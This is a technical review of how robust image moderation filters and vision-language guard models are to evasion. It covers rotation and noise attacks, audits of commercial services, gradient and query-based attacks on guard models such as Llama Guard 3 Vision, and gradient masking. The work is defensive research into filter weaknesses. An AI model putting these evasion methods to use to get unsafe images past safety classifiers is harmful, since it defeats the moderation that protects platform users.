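| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Rotation | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Calculated pixel noise | 58.8% | 21.0% |
| Removal | 11.4% | 0.8% |

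Rotation had little effect on average, and calculated noise had only slightly more. Removing the logo had a far larger effect than either and takes no skill, which supports the economic argument. However, the rotation figures in the table are averages over 12 versions of each logo, so an attacker who could try all 12 and keep the best would do better than those averages.

### Reports from 2022 to 2026

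More recent field evidence mostly concerns extremist propaganda and describes tricks without measuring how often each appears. GNET (2022), a research network on extremism and technology, reported that supporters of the Islamic State often laid emojis, watermarks or news agency logos over their material to get it past detection. Some put a BBC News logo on an official Islamic State video, which also made it hard to tell the propaganda from a news report that quoted it.

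*The TikTok caliphate* examines more than 300 jihadist videos collected between January and July 2024. It identifies five overlapping ways of evading moderation: blurring well-known leaders and symbols, disguising audio, using memes, using coded emojis, and starting with harmless content that gives way to extremist material. By October 2025, only 25 of the videos were still accessible. The platform may have eventually removed the rest, but accounts may also have deleted their own videos.

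In 2026, 404 Media reported on a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, that found 350 Islamic State accounts on Facebook. One video with more than 77,000 views had its Islamic State branding blurred to defeat automatic moderation. The researchers found that evasion tactics had changed little over the years. Israel National News reports that sellers of extremist merchandise on Instagram similarly hide parts of Nazi symbols in product photographs.

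None of these accounts mentions rotation or shifts. Blurring and covering, which Yuan and colleagues found in 2018, remain in use, but nobody has published a comparable count since, so we don't know whether rotation is still as common as it was then. The reports also can't establish that blurring kept a video online. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's researcher told 404 Media that platforms had cut their moderation teams, so an unblurred copy might have survived too. Finding out would require a direct test with and without the change, such as the one Alecci and colleagues ran on current commercial filters.

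### Google's obfuscation benchmark

Platforms see far more evasion attempts than outside researchers do, but they rarely publish them. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti et al., 2023), from Google and Google DeepMind, provides indirect evidence. Its 22 transformations are similar to tricks the team had seen people use against Google's image policy classifiers. The benchmark applies them to ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it contains no harmful pictures.

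One of the 22 changes is rotation of the whole picture, with black filling at the edges. Other spatial changes include swirls, waves and shifts in perspective. The rest cover colours, overlays, borders, pictures placed inside other pictures, and changes made with machine learning. The paper doesn't report how often each change appeared on Google's platforms, so inclusion in the benchmark is evidence only that Google's staff considered a change realistic.

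The team set the strength of each transformation by grid search, which needs no gradients, choosing the settings on which a large classifier did worst. They then looked at 50 examples and weakened the settings if more than two were unrecognisable to a person. Strong transformations make it impossible to draw fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, so the benchmark uses only 16 broad categories.

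Developers may train on 19 of the transformations. The other three are held out for testing: a coloured pattern over a grey picture, triangles of reduced contrast, and the picture placed at an angle inside another photograph, for instance on a phone screen. A classifier gets credit for a photograph only if it is right under all three. With $n_c$ photographs in category $c$, the score is

$$A = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{c=1}^{16} \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} r_{i1}\, r_{i2}\, r_{i3},$$

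where $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the classifier labels photograph $i$ correctly under transformation $j$, and 0 otherwise. A single mistake makes the product zero. This is the same idea as grid accuracy, with a grid of three very different changes, and it imitates someone who tries several tricks until one works. Averaging within each category first matters because more than half of the photographs show dogs.

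The best of 38 existing classifiers, a vision transformer, scored about 62%. To estimate what is achievable, Stimberg and colleagues counted a photograph as correct if either of two strong models got it right under each change, which gave 80%. They regard scores above 80% as realistic. The estimate is somewhat generous because combining models this way also credits lucky guesses.

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same design. Among the older convolutional networks, larger models were better at handling several changes, including rotation of the whole picture. Pretraining on a larger collection of photographs helped one family of models on every transformation, gave mixed results for another family, and had no significant benefit for a vision transformer that the team trained itself. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the effect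 of size gives some reason to expect better results from later classifiers.

Even small networks became accurate on the 19 transformations they were trained on, but they improved only to a limited extent on the three held-out ones. Larger models that had never seen any of the transformations did better on the held-out ones than a mid-sized network trained on all 19. A filter trained on past evasions could therefore still be weak against new ones.

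Stimberg and colleagues also tested adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ noise of up to 4/255. It lowered accuracy on the held-out transformations, whether or not the network was also trained on the 19 tricks. Part of the loss may be general, since noise training also makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. The result agrees with the earlier finding that noise training mostly fails to protect against rotations and shifts, and extends it to cruder changes like those that evaders use. None of the three held-out changes is a plain rotation, so the controlled experiments remain the better evidence on rotation. Training on the tricks gave no resistance to norm-bounded noise.

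## Audits of image safety filters

An audit submits a picture to a filter before and after changing it and compares the filter's decisions. Field studies can rarely do this because they lack the original picture. The largest recent audit found that simple changes reversed from under 1% to nearly half of the decisions of three commercial services, depending on the change and the service. That audit did not test rotations or shifts, and no published audit of current filters appears to have tested small ones. Tests of filters with public weights have mostly used gradients and pixel noise.

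### Three commercial services

In 2026, Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to three commercial moderation services. They tested seven image changes: two kinds of blur, two kinds of visible noise and three fixed colour changes. None was a rotation or translation. The changes require no gradients, substitute model or knowledge of the service.

The attack success rate is again the share of flagged pictures that pass after the change. Only one of the services returns an overall verdict, so the researchers had to define "flagged" for the other two. For one, they counted a picture as flagged if the service returned any warning label, and for the other, if it put any category in the top two grades of likelihood. A platform that used a different rule would get different success rates, so the figures depend on the chosen rule as well as the service.

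Before any change, the three services flagged between 91% and 98.5% of the same 1,000 pornographic pictures. One of the colour changes reversed about 6% of the decisions at the most stable service and 44% at the least stable. The other two colour changes reversed between 0.8% and 4.2%. Alecci and colleagues don't report resubmitting unaltered pictures to see whether the answers stayed the same. Ordinary variation in a service's answers could matter for the lowest rates, which amount to fewer than ten pictures, but it could hardly explain the 44%.

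Strong enough blur or noise destroys any picture, so the researchers set a limit based on a similarity score. For each picture, they took the strongest tested version that still scored above the limit and checked whether the service passed it. At a loose limit, one kind of noise reversed about 30% of decisions at two of the services and 46% at the third. Stricter limits gave lower rates.

These rates are for one change at a time, but an evader could try several. At one service, the three colour changes reversed 1.3%, 4.2% and 8.1% of decisions. Someone who tried all three on every picture would succeed on at least 8.1% of pictures, if those reversed by the two weaker changes were also reversed by the strongest, and on at most 13.6%, if no picture was reversed by more than one change. Random accuracy and grid accuracy in the rotation experiments differ in the same way, since the first measures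 accuracy under one change and the second under the worst of several.

For one service, the researchers also dropped the similarity limit and checked whether any tested strength reversed the decision. Each of the four kinds of blur and noise did so for 86% to 100% of the flagged pictures. Many decisions changed well before the maximum strength, but some of the pictures that got past the filter may have been too damaged to be useful.

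Older audits gave similar results. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) found that enough random noise always changed the labels a general image-recognition service gave to 100 photographs. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested detectors of pornography, violence and politicians on five cloud platforms. Their simple changes, which again included no rotation or shift, succeeded about 100% of the time. The 2026 audit measured 30% to 46% with a similarity limit. Without that limit, its rates are close to those of 2019, so the two audits don't show that filters have become more robust.

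*Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images* (Bethany, Seong and colleagues, 2023) used optimised noise instead. Five available filters detected 80% to 96% of unaltered unsafe pictures and, depending on the filter and the noise, 4% to 94% of altered ones. All these older figures describe systems that their operators have probably changed since.

### Similarity scores and small shifts

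The similarity limit in the 2026 audit works for blur, noise and colour, but it would give misleading results for rotations and shifts. The score, called multi-scale structural similarity, compares small windows at the same position in both pictures. One part of it measures whether the two windows have the same pattern of light and dark:

$$s = \frac{2\,\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances of the pixel values in the two windows, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, which is positive if both windows tend to be bright in the same places. Identical windows score 1. The full formula adds small constants to avoid division by zero.

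The striped row 1, 0, 1, 0 and the same row shifted by one pixel each have a variance of 1/4. Each row is bright where the other is dark, so their covariance is −1/4 and the score is −1, the lowest possible. Adding noise to the stripes until they were barely visible would give a better score, near 0.

Real pictures contain coarser patterns too. If a wave that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels shifts by $d$ pixels, the score over a full cycle is

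$$s = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{\lambda}\right).$$

After a three-pixel shift, detail that repeats every 12 pixels has a similarity score of 0, while a pattern that repeats every 100 pixels has a score of 0.98. The shift therefore lowers the score far more for a picture of grass or hair than for a picture of a face against a plain wall, though a viewer would hardly notice the shift in either picture.

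The multi-scale version reduces this effect by repeating the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the two pictures. After four halvings, a three-pixel shift is less than a fifth of a pixel. Rotation is harder to compensate for because pixels further from the centre move more. A 5° rotation moves a pixel 400 pixels from the centre by about 35 pixels, which is still more than two pixels after four halvings.

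An audit that used this score as its limit would reject many slightly tilted pictures as too different from the original, and report that rotation rarely works. A spatial audit needs either to cap the angle and shift directly, as Engstrom and colleagues did, or to rotate the altered picture back before computing the score, so that the score measures only the blur and the lost edges.

### Differences between image sets

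Alecci and colleagues ran a larger test on one service with three sets of pictures: the 1,000 pornographic pictures, 11,605 memes, and some of the pictures labelled safe or unsafe from *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The same colour change affected the three sets very differently.

| Image set | Flagged before any change | Reversed by the strongest colour change | Reversed by the other two colour changes |
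|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic pictures | 91% | 8% | 1% and 4% |
| Part of UnsafeBench | 23% | 35% | 16% and 17% |
| Memes | 12% | 21% | 14% and 14% |

The researchers conclude that robustness depends on the type of content. Memes, for instance, often get their meaning from a picture and its caption together, which could make them harder to judge.

Another possible explanation is that the flagged pictures in the last two sets scored closer to the service's threshold, so a smaller drop in score would reverse the decision. Most pictures may score far above the threshold in a set where the service flags nearly everything, but in a set where it flags only 12%, the flagged pictures could be the highest of mostly low scores, with many just above the threshold.

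A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the scores in each set follow a normal curve of the same width, with an average that lies $\mu$ standard deviations above the threshold, and that the colour change lowers every score by $d$ standard deviations. The share of decisions it reverses is

$$1 - \frac{\Phi(\mu - d)}{\Phi(\mu)},$$

where $\Phi(\mu)$ is the share of pictures above the threshold. The shares of 91%, 23% and 12% correspond to $\mu$ of 1.35, −0.73 and −1.20. A drop of $d = 0.37$ gives the measured 8% for the pornographic pictures. The same drop would reverse 41% of the decisions on the UnsafeBench pictures and 49% of those on the memes.

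So the threshold alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the table, even if the service handled all three kinds of content equally well. But the model fits the details less well. It wrongly predicts that memes are the least stable set, and for the mildest colour change it predicts rates of 9% and 12%, where the measured rates are 17% and 14%. Real scores also may not follow a normal curve. A low share of flagged pictures can also mean that the set contains many harmless ones, which the service may have scored near zero. Human annotators labelled only about 40% of the whole UnsafeBench set as unsafe.

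The service returns confidence scores, so researchers could test the threshold explanation by comparing pictures from different sets that started with the same score. If their decisions still reversed at different rates, the content would be responsible. Qu and colleagues' results on other filters offer some support for the threshold explanation. Their gradient-based attacks on four open classifiers tended to succeed on pictures where the classifier had been less confident.

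The source of the images could also matter. About half of UnsafeBench is AI-generated, and the classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested were mostly less confident and less robust on AI-generated images. The 21% result for memes is weak evidence about hateful memes because, according to the service's documentation, its hate category applies only to text. The service presumably flagged those memes for sexual, violent or self-harm content.

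The service reversed its decisions on UnsafeBench pictures most often for self-harm, less often for sexual content and least often for violence. Qu and colleagues found that other filters were also much less accurate on self-harm than on sexual content. Less certainty about self-harm would explain both findings, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Rotation tests on related systems

No audit of small rotations on current filters seems to exist. The nearest evidence comes from large rotations and from systems that perform other tasks. For example, Yuan and colleagues ran a side test on two older filters, but used only rotations of more than 30°.

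Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, rotated pictures of cats by at least 45° and submitted them to four general image-recognition services. They found that rotation, like noise and colour changes, could degrade the services' answers. Their success rate counts every picture whose top label isn't "cat", including those that the service got wrong before any change. One service recognised only 58 of the 100 unaltered cats, so the success rate against it would have been 42% without an attack. Alecci and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only pictures that the service flagged before the attack.

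Two works from 2026 cover newer models. *BIAS-ID* tested detectors of AI-generated images on pictures rotated in steps of 45°. Some detectors did worse at the diagonal angles than after quarter turns, as Yuan and colleagues saw with older filters. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* examined how Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google, describes rotated photographs of people. In one of its three detailed cases, the model mistook a rotated elderly man for an animal. The smallest rotation was 45°, and describing a face is a different task from deciding whether a picture breaks a rule.

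Small rotations probably have some effect on filters, since they change the answers of ordinary classifiers and of the vision-language models on which many newer filters are based. The size of the effect is unknown, and rates measured on ImageNet classifiers can't be used to estimate it. A filter with only two possible answers may have a wide margin when the violation is blatant, and a company may have trained it on tilted pictures, as Google's obfuscation benchmark suggests some do.

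### Open filters under gradient attacks

Qu and colleagues used gradients to attack seven open classifiers. Of the five conventional ones, four add a small classifier or a similar component to CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, and the fifth, NudeNet, is a convolutional network trained from scratch. The other two are the vision-language models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. A separate language model classified their text answers as "safe" or "unsafe".

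For each classifier, the researchers drew three samples of 500 pictures that it classified correctly. They added noise with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01, which is about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255 and less than a third of the usual limit on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy on real photographs. The one-step attack follows the gradient once, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the classifier's decision boundary.

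| Noise | Five conventional classifiers | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.9–100% | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| One-step attack | 10.5–70.7% | 78.4% | 62.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0–0.2% | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| DeepFool | 4.7–42.3% | 45.8% | 16.3% |
| Average of the four | 29.9–50.7% | 72.5% | 56.3% |

Qu and colleagues summarise each classifier by its average score across the attack methods. This makes the conventional classifiers look better than they are, because nearly all of them score 100% under random noise. With that score, a classifier that failed on every optimised picture would still average 25%. An attacker would choose the most effective method, and projected gradient descent leaves the conventional classifiers with almost no correct answers.

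The vision-language models did better, which the researchers attribute to their large pretrained components. But the attacks on them were probably further from the worst case. Projected gradient descent is usually stronger than DeepFool, and it was by far the most effective attack on the conventional classifiers. On LLaVA, however, it left accuracy 25 points higher than DeepFool did, which suggests that it got stuck. Steering a model towards a particular sentence is also a less direct goal than lowering one score, and the researchers allowed at most 100 steps. The figures for these two models are therefore loose upper bounds on their robustness.

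The robustness test excluded GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that classified unaltered pictures best, because the test's attacks need gradients, which OpenAI doesn't release. The test therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4V was robust. A search that used only the model's answers could have included it.

The researchers then trained LLaVA further on their own labelled images. The resulting filter kept 95.2% accuracy on average across the four kinds of noise and 92.6% under projected gradient descent, a striking gain for training that wasn't aimed at resisting attacks. The gain could be real, since more training may move images further from the decision boundary, but gradient masking could also explain part of it. The researchers don't report a gradient-free check.

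### Robust encoders for detecting unsafe images

A more direct defence is to train the part of the filter that processes the picture. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, began with a detector that the organisation LAION used to clean a public collection of billions of pictures. In this detector, a CLIP encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses the list to label the picture safe or unsafe. With full access to both parts and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, the researchers reduced the detector's accuracy to 0% on both safe and unsafe pictures.

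They then trained CLIP encoders to give almost the same list of numbers for a picture with and without noise. If $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one, training minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta)\big\|_2^2,$$

the largest distance that noise within the limit can create. This is adversarial training without labels. Because the new encoder stays close to the original on unaltered pictures, other software built for CLIP can still use it.

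The researchers turned the encoder into a filter by giving each new picture the label of its nearest neighbor in a pool of 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples. The table gives results for an attacker who knows the encoder but not the classifier or the pool.

| Detector | Safe pictures passed | Unsafe pictures flagged | Unsafe pictures flagged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 28.2% |
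| Ordinary CLIP with example pool | 95.4% | 99.4% | 4.2% |
| Robust CLIP with example pool | 92.2% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION detector and robust CLIP together | 89.6% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The robust encoder raised detection under attack from 4% to 83%, with a small loss on unaltered unsafe pictures. Adding the LAION detector raised detection under attack to 91%, but the two together wrongly flag many more safe pictures than the LAION detector alone. If a platform received a million pictures and 3% were unsafe, the LAION detector would wrongly flag about 17,000 safe ones, and the combination about 101,000. The combination is also easy to trick into flagging safe pictures. When the attacker added noise to make safe pictures look unsafe, the combination passed only 9.3% of them.

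The 82.8% isn't comparable with the LAION detector's 0% under full access, because the attacker in the 82.8% test had less information. Croce and colleagues tested the same encoders with a gradient-free attack on a different task, judging which pictures look alike. That attack found no weakness that the gradient attack had missed, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the gain.

None of this concerns rotation. Noise training barely improved the spatial robustness of CIFAR-10 classifiers and reduced it on MNIST, and nobody seems to have measured how it affects the spatial robustness of a safety filter. The robust encoder might even perform worse than the ordinary one on rotated images.

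### Guard models for chatbots

Many recent open filters are vision-language models that companies place in front of a chatbot. These guard models check the user's image and text, and sometimes the chatbot's reply, against a list of rules.

Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, tested Meta's guard model on 100 harmful conversations. Without an attack, it missed 21% of the harmful prompts. Projected gradient descent on the picture, with a limit of 8/255, raised that to 70%. As a success rate in the sense used for the commercial services, this is at least

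$$\frac{70 - 21}{100 - 21} \approx 62\%.$$

When the model also checked the chatbot's reply, the same attack raised the share of missed harmful responses only from 6% to 22%, or to 27% with no limit on the noise. The model classifies a reply mainly by its words, which the altered picture doesn't change. A platform that screens uploaded pictures lacks this protection because it has no reply to check.

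An attacker can also try to get harmless pictures flagged. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that this could disrupt a service, though Chi and colleagues thought it "does not seem to be a useful goal". For example, someone could post slightly altered holiday photographs, and the service would block requests from people who reused them. Shi, Zhou and colleagues used gradients to attack Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard, QwenGuard and ShieldVLM. With alterations limited to 8/255, the models flagged 70% to 81% of the harmless pictures, even alongside questions that the attacker hadn't seen. With a limit of 16/255, they flagged 76% to 86%.

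Compressing or blurring the pictures first lowered the attack success rate against one model from 78% to between 61% and 71%. Pictures made for one guard model fooled another less than 4% of the time.

LlavaGuard and the filter that Qu and colleagues trained are both versions of LLaVA trained further on labelled unsafe pictures. LlavaGuard gave the wrong answer for about three-quarters of attacked pictures, and the other filter did so for less than a tenth. However, Shi and colleagues, who attacked LlavaGuard, allowed noise three times as large as Qu and colleagues did and took 2,000 steps instead of at most 100, so the difference in results may reflect the strength of the attacks more than the quality of the filters.

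*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a filter based on Gemma 3 that lets platforms set their own threshold. There appears to be no published test of it on altered pictures, though Alecci and colleagues name it and LlavaGuard as targets for future work. The adjustable threshold would let researchers measure how an attack's success rate changes as the filter becomes stricter, and how many harmless pictures the filter then flags.

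### Altered pictures that people can still recognise

A reversed decision is a successful evasion only if the picture was harmful in the first place and a viewer can still recognise the harmful content after the change. The success rate reported by Alecci and colleagues does not establish either condition, because it is based on each service's own first answer rather than on human labels, which may not match company policies. Some of the reversed decisions may therefore have corrected false alarms.

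They describe the content as still recognisable after the fixed colour changes, which is plausible, but they report no test with human viewers. For noise and blur, they rely on the similarity score. Li and colleagues point out that people easily recognise a politician in a picture with many altered pixels, so a low score doesn't mean that the content is gone. A high score doesn't mean that it is still there either, because a blur over one small region can hide the only offending detail and barely affect the score, in which case the filter would be right to change its answer.

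Qu and colleagues altered the style and layout of 40 unsafe pictures, then checked the results by eye and removed every version whose content had changed. That left 17 originals and 153 altered versions, on which three classifiers generally did worse as the changes became stronger. An audit could check a small sample this way to estimate what share of its reversed decisions would matter in practice.

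This problem mostly disappears for small rotations, because people still recognise a picture tilted by 10° as long as the important part stays in the frame. An audit of small rotations would therefore measure evasion more cleanly than one of heavy noise, provided that it started from pictures that people agreed were harmful.

*On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification (2025)* examines models that sort pictures into private and public, and notes that opposite changes can cancel out. If a filter stops flagging 50 harmful pictures and starts flagging 50 other harmful ones, its detection rate stays the same although 100 decisions have changed. The success rate does count the first 50, since it tracks each picture that was flagged before the change. But it omits harmful pictures that the filter flags only after the change, so it can't show whether the filter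 has become less strict overall or merely less consistent.

### Layered moderation

Alecci and colleagues conclude that platforms shouldn't rely on just one of these services. They recommend combining several signals, testing them regularly on altered pictures and sending doubtful cases to further checks or to people. At least one provider, OpenAI, gives similar advice in its *Moderation* guide, telling developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. Chi and colleagues also recommend checking both the prompt and the reply.

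A second filter helps less if it misses the same pictures as the first. If two filters each miss 30% of altered pictures and their failures are independent, only 9% get past both, but if they miss exactly the same pictures, the full 30% do. Alecci and colleagues gave the same 1,000 pictures to all three services but don't report how many altered versions passed all of them.

The adverts that Yuan and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how much filters' mistakes overlap. Each of the four filters tested missed between 60% and 72% of the adverts. If the filters had failed independently, between 13% and 27% of the adverts would have got past all four, but 35.6% did. The filters therefore made somewhat similar mistakes, although together they still caught many adverts that any single filter missed.

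Separate filters may help more against optimised noise. Shi and colleagues measured low transfer rates, which suggests that a second guard model would often disagree with one that the noise had fooled. Simple changes don't depend on the details of one model, which is probably why they affected all three commercial services. Rotations could behave like the noise or like the simple changes, and finding out would require giving the same rotated pictures to several filters.

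If a platform blocks every picture that any filter flags, adding filters will also block more harmless pictures, as happened when the LAION detector was combined with robust CLIP. Having people review doubtful pictures avoids some of these mistakes but exposes the reviewers to disturbing material, and Bethany and colleagues note that courts have recognised the harm this causes.

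## What a filter test can learn with and without gradients

The person testing a filter's robustness may be its developer, who has the weights; a customer, who receives a score for each picture; or an outsider, who learns only whether a picture passed. The tester's access determines which attacks they can run. It also affects how much a failed attack shows about the filter's robustness, since a weak attack can fail even against a weak filter.

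A tester might search without gradients because they are unavailable, because they are misleading, or because real evaders use simple edits. These reasons lead to different tests. Only testers without the model's weights lack gradients, and they can partly make up for that by using a substitute model. Misleading gradients are also a problem for the developer, who has the weights. If evaders mostly rotate, blur or cover their pictures, a test should include those edits even when the gradients work.

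### What each method needs

A first-order attack needs the filter's weights. A tester without them can use a transfer attack, which means attacking a substitute model and submitting the altered pictures to the real filter. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) notes that the attack's success depends on how similar the two models are.

If the filter returns scores, the tester can run a search directly on it. The Square Attack, a widely used random search for pixel noise, changes the colours in a randomly chosen square and keeps the change if it shrinks the correct answer's lead over the alternatives. For a filter, that lead is how far the score lies above the threshold for flagging.

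When a test returns only the filter's decision, most small changes to a picture have no visible effect, so the search starts from a picture that the filter already gets wrong, as in the Boundary Attack. Many methods repeatedly halve the distance between that picture and the original until they reach the decision boundary, then try small random changes there and use the resulting decisions to estimate which way the boundary faces.

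A sweep over rotations and shifts, whether by grid search or worst-of-k, also needs only decisions.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it looks for | Queries to the filter per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order attack | Weights | The most damaging noise within a limit | None, but tens or hundreds of gradient steps |
| Transfer attack | A substitute model | Weaknesses that both models share | One |
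| Score-based search | Scores | The lowest score within a limit | Dozens or more |
| Decision-based search | Decisions | The smallest change that reverses the decision | Up to thousands |
| Sweep over three parameters | Decisions | Any listed setting that reverses the decision | 10 for worst-of-10, 775 for the full grid |

The contrast between dozens and thousands of queries comes from *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and applies to pixel noise. NIST gives a lower estimate for recent decision-based methods, typically under a thousand queries.

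*Random Logit Scaling* also proposes a defence that multiplies all the model's raw scores by one random positive number, chosen anew for each query. This doesn't change which score is highest, so the decision stays the same, but a search that compares scores between queries gets unreliable information. A tester who relied on the scores could mistake the search's failure for robustness, and should repeat the test using decisions alone.

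### What a gradient costs in queries

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A tester with scores can estimate how the loss changes with one of them, $x_i$, by nudging it up and down:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ means that only number $i$ changes. This two-sided finite difference takes two queries per number, or 301,056 for one gradient. At ten queries a second, that is more than eight hours. An attack with 40 gradient steps would take two weeks for one picture. A developer with the weights can get the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass, which takes about as much computing as a few queries.

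For a rotation and two shifts, the same method needs only six queries per step. Anyone with fine-grained scores could run the 200-step first-order attack of Engstrom and colleagues with 1,200 queries. The full grid takes 775 queries and finds far more failures, so gradient ascent is a poor choice for rotations even for a tester who has access to the gradients.

Score-based attacks on pixels avoid most of the cost by changing all the pixels at once in a random pattern $u_j$. With $m$ such patterns, the estimated gradient is

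$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + h u_j) - L(x - h u_j)}{2h}\, u_j.$$

If the $m$ patterns are random normal noise, the cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{m/(m+d)}$ for a picture with $d$ numbers. A cosine of 1 means the direction is perfect, and 0 means it is useless. Fifty patterns, or 100 queries, give about 0.018. Each step therefore makes little progress, but the attacker can take about 3,000 steps with the queries needed for one full gradient.

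ZOO, which *Back in Black* (2021) describes as one of the first attacks of this kind, estimated gradients from queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that later work moved towards random search, which can need far fewer queries.

Finite differences also require precise scores. One of the commercial services that Alecci and colleagues audited returns only a coarse grade of likelihood. A tiny change to the picture would rarely change the grade, so the estimated slope would nearly always be zero, but a sweep would still work.

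*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks, all using pixel noise. Among both score-based and decision-based attacks, the best methods combined queries with a substitute model, whose gradients helped them choose what to try. Gradients are therefore useful for pixel noise even when they come from a model other than the one being attacked.

### When gradients mislead

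Having the weights doesn't guarantee useful gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against pixel noise, all from the same conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, within the limits the defences' designers had set.

One defence replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. The output stays constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 80% to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without this encoding.

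Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture, which made the gradient different on every run. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. A third kind of defence passes the picture through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

A tester can often spot masking from the results. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

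- Attacks without the weights do better than attacks with them.
- A single gradient step does better than many.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradients missed.
- A larger limit on the noise doesn't raise the success rate, or removing the limit doesn't bring it to 100%.

The original tests of the ones-and-zeros defence had already shown such a sign. Pictures made to fool a different model lowered the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack with full access left it at 80%.

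Those defences are now obsolete, but masking still occurs. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained a small CIFAR-10 network by rewarding correct guesses. It was 55.77% accurate under projected gradient descent, compared with 5.00% for the same design with ordinary training. The attack's $\ell_2$ limit was 7, which is 14 times the usual 0.5, so a tester should be suspicious of 56% accuracy.

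In a transfer test, the reward-trained network was 48.84% accurate on attack pictures computed from its own gradients, but only 8.29% accurate on pictures computed from the ordinarily trained network. Pictures that fooled the reward-trained network existed, but its own gradients didn't lead to them. Successive attack steps on that network tended to point in slightly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.2, compared with about 0.8 on the ordinary one.

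Zou and colleagues also report 11.96% accuracy for the reward-trained network and 11.6% for the ordinary one under the Square Attack, so the apparent advantage has almost disappeared. These figures probably include failures that earlier attacks had found, since the Square Attack came last in a standard series and the accuracies never rise from one attack to the next.

Rotations produce some of the same warning signs, since ten random tries beat 200 gradient steps, but hidden gradients are not the cause. This happens even with ordinary networks, whose gradients are good enough for noise attacks to reduce their accuracy to zero. The gradient with respect to the angle is correct, but following it doesn't lead to the worst angle because the loss has many separate peaks.

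Athalye and colleagues define one kind of masking broadly enough that it could include this case. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A tester can often repair masked gradients by smoothing a jump or averaging over randomness, and then return to a first-order attack. If the gradient is correct but the surface is uneven, there is nothing to repair, so the tester has to search the whole range.

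A developer can start to tell the two apart by comparing the computed slopes for the angle and the shifts with finite differences, which takes six queries. If they disagree, something in the software is breaking the gradient. If they agree, the loss may be uneven or flat, and plotting it against the angle will show which. The comparison misses some kinds of masking. In the noise-trained MNIST network described earlier, many slopes really are zero below the learned cut-offs, so both calculations would give zero.

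### Transfer when data and architecture differ

An outside tester rarely knows what data or network design a company used. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. They trained 72 classifiers on three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and varied the network design (three options), the search engine used to collect the pictures (two) and the ratio between the two classes (four). They then tested attack pictures made on each classifier against the others for the same task.

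When the substitute and the target had different designs, most attacks were barely effective, even though the tuning allowed noise of up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The most successful attack was the only one designed for transfer. Differences in the training images and class ratios also mattered, though the effect of the images varied by task.

The class ratio in a filter's training pictures could affect which attacks work. In tests on a classifier of men and women, when the rarer class made up only 20% of the target's training pictures, attacks on pictures from that class worked whatever the class ratio in the substitute's training pictures, while attacks on pictures from the more common class mostly failed. Unsafe pictures are often the rarer class, so getting an unsafe picture past a filter might be easier than getting a harmless one flagged, but nobody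 has shown that the result holds for filters.

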